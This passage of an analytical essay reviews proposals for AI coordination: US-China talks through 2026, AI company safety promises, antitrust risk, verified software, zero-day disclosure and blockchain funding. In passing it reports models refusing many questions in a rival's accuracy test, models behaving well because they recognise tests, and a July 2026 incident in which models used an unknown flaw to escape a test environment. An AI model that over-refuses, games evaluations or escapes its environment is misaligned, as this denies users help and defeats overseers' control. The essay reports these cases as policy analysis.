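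A low-stakes topic may not stay low-stakes. Self-driving cars were meant to help the two countries cooperate, but they became the subject of another security dispute. The cars carry cameras and a connection to their manufacturer, so they can collect information about the places they drive through. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule to keep Chinese software for connected and self-driving cars out of the American market.

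Brian Tse took up the low-stakes proposal in the 2019 report by Duettmann and colleagues. He wanted AI developers in China and elsewhere to work together to reduce the risk of accidents, misuse, and the pressure to race, and to commit to sharing the benefits widely. The last two goals are high-stakes, because if the leading developers could agree not to race and to share what they gained, they would have solved most of the problem that the easier steps were supposed to prepare them for.

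Tse expected that developers could keep talking when their governments could not, because AI researchers share methods and values across borders and technical questions are less political. He was encouraged that Xi Jinping had offered to work with other countries on AI security and that Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an organization of companies and non-profits. Tse also saw obstacles. The United States was screening Chinese investments, scrutinizing academic exchanges and prosecuting more cases of economic espionage, and some feared that even a well-meant technical exchange could help the other side's military.

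The obstacles soon proved serious. Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020. The most visible progress since then has come from presidents and ministers, whom the white paper treated as the least reliable source of it.

### Official talks up to late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay with people. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

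In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the countries' mechanism for economic and trade talks. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the next round is scheduled for November.

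The announcements raised the vocabulary problem again. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Trump dislikes the term AI and had proposed the new name for the whole technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not. The difference may be harmless, but an official who took "super intelligence" in the researchers' usual sense might not report an accident with a lesser system.

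Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the November talks should cover, lists what the two sides still had to decide: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if a country fails to report one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that in mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. These details matter because a government that has lost control of a model may not want its main rival to know.

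Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). On November 24, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next round was still due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. By Bessent's account in AsiaOne, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. This extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, which is more than the white paper's pessimism about military talks would suggest. But Duettmann and colleagues doubted that states would use less AI in their militaries, and the new agreement does not require them to. Udinmwen (2026), in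 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who spends a few seconds approving an AI's list of targets might count as involved.

### Whether the contacts help

The talks have at least continued despite considerable friction. The presidents met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department announced its latest chip restrictions. Yuyuan Tantian, whose sources included participants in unofficial US-China talks, reported that prospects for cooperation looked better than a few months earlier. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That makes talks worthwhile for the United States even without an agreement, but it gives China a reason to reveal less.

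Starting with easy subjects also has some support. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that progress on agricultural trade, which is much simpler than AI or chips, could build trust between the two sides. This is almost exactly the white paper's argument, but it is a prediction, and nobody has shown that more agricultural trade makes a government more willing to accept limits on AI.

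Rivalry has kept the hardest subjects out of discussion. The September talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, although these are the main American attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump has refused to slow development because he thinks China would catch up. In 2018 his first administration rejected "international commitments rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios", and in Shenzhen he again opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

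Xi's more cooperative position may also serve China's interests, because a country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, so the two governments disagree about the forum as well as the rules. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations further.

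The optimists and pessimists are partly talking about different things. Governments can warn each other about accidents while competing as hard as before. Bessent made this point when he insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs must keep their lead. Of Tse's four subjects, the 2026 talks deal with accidents and perhaps misuse, but they have produced no limit on racing and no commitment to share the benefits. An incident channel is worth having because it could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not give anyone more time to make AGI safe, which was the white paper's main argument for coordination.

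## Proposals for AI companies, computer security and blockchain

Duettmann and colleagues also proposed steps that do not need a treaty. AI companies could make public promises and do safety research together, engineers could replace insecure computer systems, and people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency could fund safety work. These steps would gain time only if they changed what a company does when it or a rival is close to AGI.

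### Public promises and joint research

In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues saw little collaboration among AI companies. The exceptions were several joint papers by Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the Partnership on AI, whose members commit to cooperation, trust and openness. They wanted more of both, because outsiders can hold a company to a public promise. They thought such promises would be especially valuable from organizations that work mainly on making AI more capable, but doubted that company statements would matter as much in China.

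The report's example of joint research was a 2017 project by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human feedback. A person repeatedly chose the better of two short clips, and the system inferred from these choices what the person wanted. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The collaboration succeeded but did not slow anyone down. OpenAI later used the same method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which intensified the race. Companies find it easiest to cooperate on safety research that also improves their products.

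In 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. A rival has more reason to look for faults than a company testing its own product. But neither company delayed a model because of these tests, and Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude that August.

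### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The white paper cites OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows when OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would help. With five teams, the expected gap between each team and the next is a sixth of the maximum capability. If the second team drops out, the leader's expected lead doubles to a third, so the leader can be much more careful. Any help it receives increases the lead further. But if the fourth team drops out, the lead stays the same. The clause is therefore most useful when OpenAI is a close second, which is also when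 it would give up the most by stopping.

The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the company turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out that mission. Delaware set a similar condition, according to Delaware News (2025). But the California agreement requires advance notice only for changes such as a new mission or a change of control, and does not list changes to the Charter. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring welcomed the renewed promise but added that it would bind the corporation legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

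OpenAI also has a newer set of principles that doesn't include the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further, but he does not promise to stop competing. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that these newer principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website in August. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to explain what it had done to prepare to use it.

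Even if OpenAI is sincere, it might never apply the clause, because it would have to decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious. In November 2026, Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe (Katz 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He may have good reasons for doubt, but a company should not be the only judge of its main competitor's safety when a favorable judgment would oblige it to stop competing.

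### When a promise is costly to keep

Companies can easily make public promises that they later fail to keep. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team never received that share. Duettmann and colleagues had hoped that publicity would make companies accountable, but outsiders could not see how OpenAI was using its computers.

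A promise is more credible if outsiders can see when it applies and someone independent decides whether the company has kept it. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. A safety committee of its nonprofit board can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice, according to Not For Private Gain. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information first. Neither arrangement lets an outsider invoke the stop-and-assist clause.

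Legal penalties make a promise more credible still, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's voluntary safety framework with the one it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. In the voluntary version, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model further once the model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The version that exposes OpenAI to penalties in California does not include this commitment.

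A company can also show that it is serious by making a sacrifice now. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. I find the delay more convincing than a promise, because it gives an advantage to competitors that are still working. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and continued its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

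### The risk of an illegal agreement

A joint slowdown would allow more time, but it could break American antitrust law, because agreements between competitors to hold back products usually harm customers. The law still allows each company to slow down on its own. The white paper's chapter on companies does not mention the antitrust problem.

The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Duettmann and colleagues' white paper advised companies to signal cooperation in public, but the plaintiffs are using such signals as evidence against them.

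Six days before the suit, Altman suggested in an interview with Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that a coordinated safety plan might be coming soon. Five days after the suit, he addressed the UN Security Council and called for global standards, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. At the end of November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards while defending commercial competition as a source of progress.

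Agreeing on how to test models probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on when to train them, but it also gains less time. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law that slowed every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies do not collude by obeying a law. But companies would then depend on governments, and Duettmann and colleagues had hoped they could go ahead without them.

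### What to publish

Sharing information about capabilities can make a close race more dangerous, so Duettmann and colleagues included three ideas for sharing more selectively, taken from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks before publishing. A developer could keep a model on its own computers and license access to it. Groups could share some results only with people who would use them for safety or security.

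In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for spam or fake news. It released the full version that November. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to release systems gradually.

The report by Duettmann and colleagues includes a session on publication that Peter Eckersley led at Foresight's 2019 meeting. Participants suggested that papers should have a section on unintended consequences, but warned that requiring one could become a box-ticking exercise. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year.

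Controlled access has been much more successful. Customers of the leading American companies send requests to a model without receiving a copy, so the company can block dangerous uses and withdraw access. This also protects its trade secrets and lets it charge for every request. Participants in the 2019 session had worried that companies might use social responsibility as an excuse for secrecy, and it is hard to tell whether a company restricts access out of responsibility or commercial interest. Developers often let people download their models when they see a commercial advantage in it, and they cannot take the copies back.

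### Making safety research attractive

Duettmann and colleagues thought safety research lagged because progress on it was hard to measure. Young researchers need clear results to get jobs and grants, and it is easier to show that a system has become more capable than to show that it has better values. The most prestigious journals and conferences also had not traditionally focused on safety. But senior researchers were becoming less skeptical of the field and could now set out concrete problems for junior colleagues.

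One of the white paper's models was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which includes problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that is the fastest route. Duettmann and colleagues hoped that partial solutions would convince skeptics that progress was possible. The danger is that researchers will work on whatever they can measure, such as how an AI model behaves in tests, even though the model may behave well because it has learned to recognize tests.

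Duettmann and colleagues also suggested presenting safety as security, since nobody wants to deploy an insecure system. The British government did this in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It kept the work on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but announced that the institute would not focus on bias, whereas the 2018 report had counted fairness as part of a well-designed AI system. The word "security" also suggests an attacker, but an AI with the wrong goals could cause a disaster without one.

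### Computers that nobody can secure

According to Duettmann and colleagues, many computers were "insecurable", meaning they could not be made secure. Secure software is little help if the operating system has flaws, and a secure operating system is little help if somebody has tampered with the hardware. Much of the American hardware supply chain ran through China, and American intelligence agencies had worked to weaken encryption standards used around the world, so neither country could fully trust its machines.

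This matters for coordination because a thief could steal a careful developer's AGI and deploy it carelessly. Duettmann also warned in 2017 that an AGI might use software flaws to escape from confinement. The word "insecurable" is too strong for most uses of computers, but it fits AGI better. Banks manage with imperfect computers because they can limit their losses and reverse many fraudulent payments, whereas a single failure with AGI could be permanent.

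The white paper's main technical remedy was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Its developers proved mathematically that its code does what the specification requires, and a computer checked the proof. It had also withstood a simulated attack by professionals. But Duettmann and colleagues acknowledged that the proof assumes the hardware works as described. In January 2018, researchers had revealed that common processors leak secrets through small differences in timing. The proof does not cover these leaks or the programs that run on top of seL4.

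Engineers now use seL4 in some military systems and cars, but most servers and personal computers still run on much larger, unverified systems, partly because verification takes so much work. The original proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. Duettmann suggested testing whether AI could speed up this work. I think this is one of the best ideas in the series, because a computer can check a proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it.

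### Disclosing and finding unknown flaws

Intelligence agencies collect zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, to use in attacks. Duettmann and colleagues proposed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) privately tell the affected companies about the flaws it holds and publish any that remain after a deadline, perhaps 12 years. Security researchers often give companies only 90 days. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average, so most would be useless before the deadline. A 12-year deadline makes sense only if it is meant to give companies time to rebuild their systems, which was the aim in the 2017 version.

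The argument for disclosing software flaws is strong, because flaws kept secret can leak. The WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in British hospitals in 2017, used a flaw that the NSA had kept secret until it leaked. But a country that discloses a flaw helps its rivals fix their computers and gives up a way to spy on them. American agencies already weigh these interests case by case. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which could help it spy as well as defend against attacks.

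Duettmann and colleagues also expected software that could discover new flaws during an attack, probably before AGI. This has largely happened. In a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 that they had not. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated its model Astra at the critical level for cyber capability under its own framework. Not For Private Gain describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models used an unknown flaw to escape a test environment.

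The second half of the forecast was that existing computer systems would not survive such software. They have so far, partly because defenders can use it too. DARPA's contest rewarded fixing flaws as well as finding them, much as the 2017 report had recommended. Altman wants to use AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page for November lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Defense works best where repairs are quick. A cloud company can update its servers in hours, but a power station may run old software for decades.

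### Security through hostile testing

Duettmann and colleagues thought that people might learn from the blockchain world how to build more secure systems. Anyone who finds a flaw in a cryptocurrency can steal money immediately, so attackers have a reason to look for flaws. Weak systems should fail early, leaving only those that have survived constant attack. People could then gradually move other activities onto these systems, without having to replace all the world's software at once.

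Duettmann's 2017 example was the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 an attacker took more than $50 million from it. She wrote that such losses were final, although most Ethereum users had agreed to change the ledger and return the money. The 2018 version mentions this exception.

Later thefts expose a bigger weakness in the ordinary computers people use to reach blockchains. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. Ethereum itself worked as designed, and years of attacks have made the core of the largest blockchains sturdy.

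### Markets that pay for safety research

The white paper also proposed markets in which researchers could profit from progress on AI safety. Suppose a sponsor sells shares that pay $1 each if somebody solves a certain safety problem by 2030, and the price is 20 cents. A researcher with a promising result could buy 1,000 shares for $200, publish the result, and sell the shares for $500 if the price rose to 50 cents. Others could then build on the work and profit in the same way, whereas an ordinary prize might reward only the team that finished first.

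This requires someone to decide whether the problem has been solved, which is difficult for the same reason that safety research is hard to measure. Researchers could also exaggerate a weak result and sell before anyone noticed. Duettmann and colleagues warned that such markets might reward illegal acts. Gnosis, the company they cited, developed code that the large prediction market Polymarket uses, but people mostly use Polymarket to bet on subjects such as elections and sports. Such markets have not become an important source of money for AI safety.

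### From automatic penalties to reliable records

In 2017 Duettmann described a much more drastic use of blockchain, in which countries could sign a smart contract that would automatically publish the national secrets of any country that broke an agreement on AGI. If the penalty outweighed the advantage of getting AGI first, no country would have a reason to cheat. She compared this to mutually assured destruction and acknowledged that hackers or programming errors could trigger the penalty, a danger familiar from Cold War ideas for a doomsday machine.

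A more basic difficulty is that a smart contract cannot detect what happens inside a data center, so somebody has to report that a country has cheated. Whoever makes that report effectively controls the penalty. The countries would also have to give a computer program access to their most damaging secrets, which no sensible government would do.

By 2018 Duettmann and colleagues had scaled back their proposal. They doubted that anyone could write a complete contract or connect it to real-world consequences, but thought a blockchain could still record what each party had done. Each new entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so changing an old entry leaves a visible break. This helps in a dispute, but it proves only that nobody altered the record later. A country could still lie in the original entry or leave out a secret project.

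In the 2019 report by Duettmann and colleagues, Pindar Wong tried to close this gap by suggesting that AI chips could produce digital tokens as evidence of the training they had carried out. If one country's tokens suddenly jumped, others might take it as a warning that the country was pulling ahead. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) develops a related idea in more detail, in which chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model so that inspectors can check the developer's account of its training. Shavit's scheme does not need a blockchain, but like Wong's, it requires inspectors to know where the chips are.

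Governments have not adopted smart contracts to control AGI. Foresight Institute kept working on cryptography and AI, but after two workshops it still called the combined field "nascent but promising".

### Cryptocurrency fortunes

The simplest blockchain proposal, and the one with the greatest effect, was that people who had become very rich in cryptocurrency might fund safety research. Duettmann and colleagues noticed that some of them cared about privacy and safe AI. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Buterin also gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

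Cryptocurrency funding was not always reliable. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX financed a charitable fund that had promised about $160 million by September 2022, partly for AI safety. FTX collapsed that November, leaving some researchers without their grants and others facing demands to return the money. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from customers. He had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, so cryptocurrency wealth helped fund the AI race as well as safety research.
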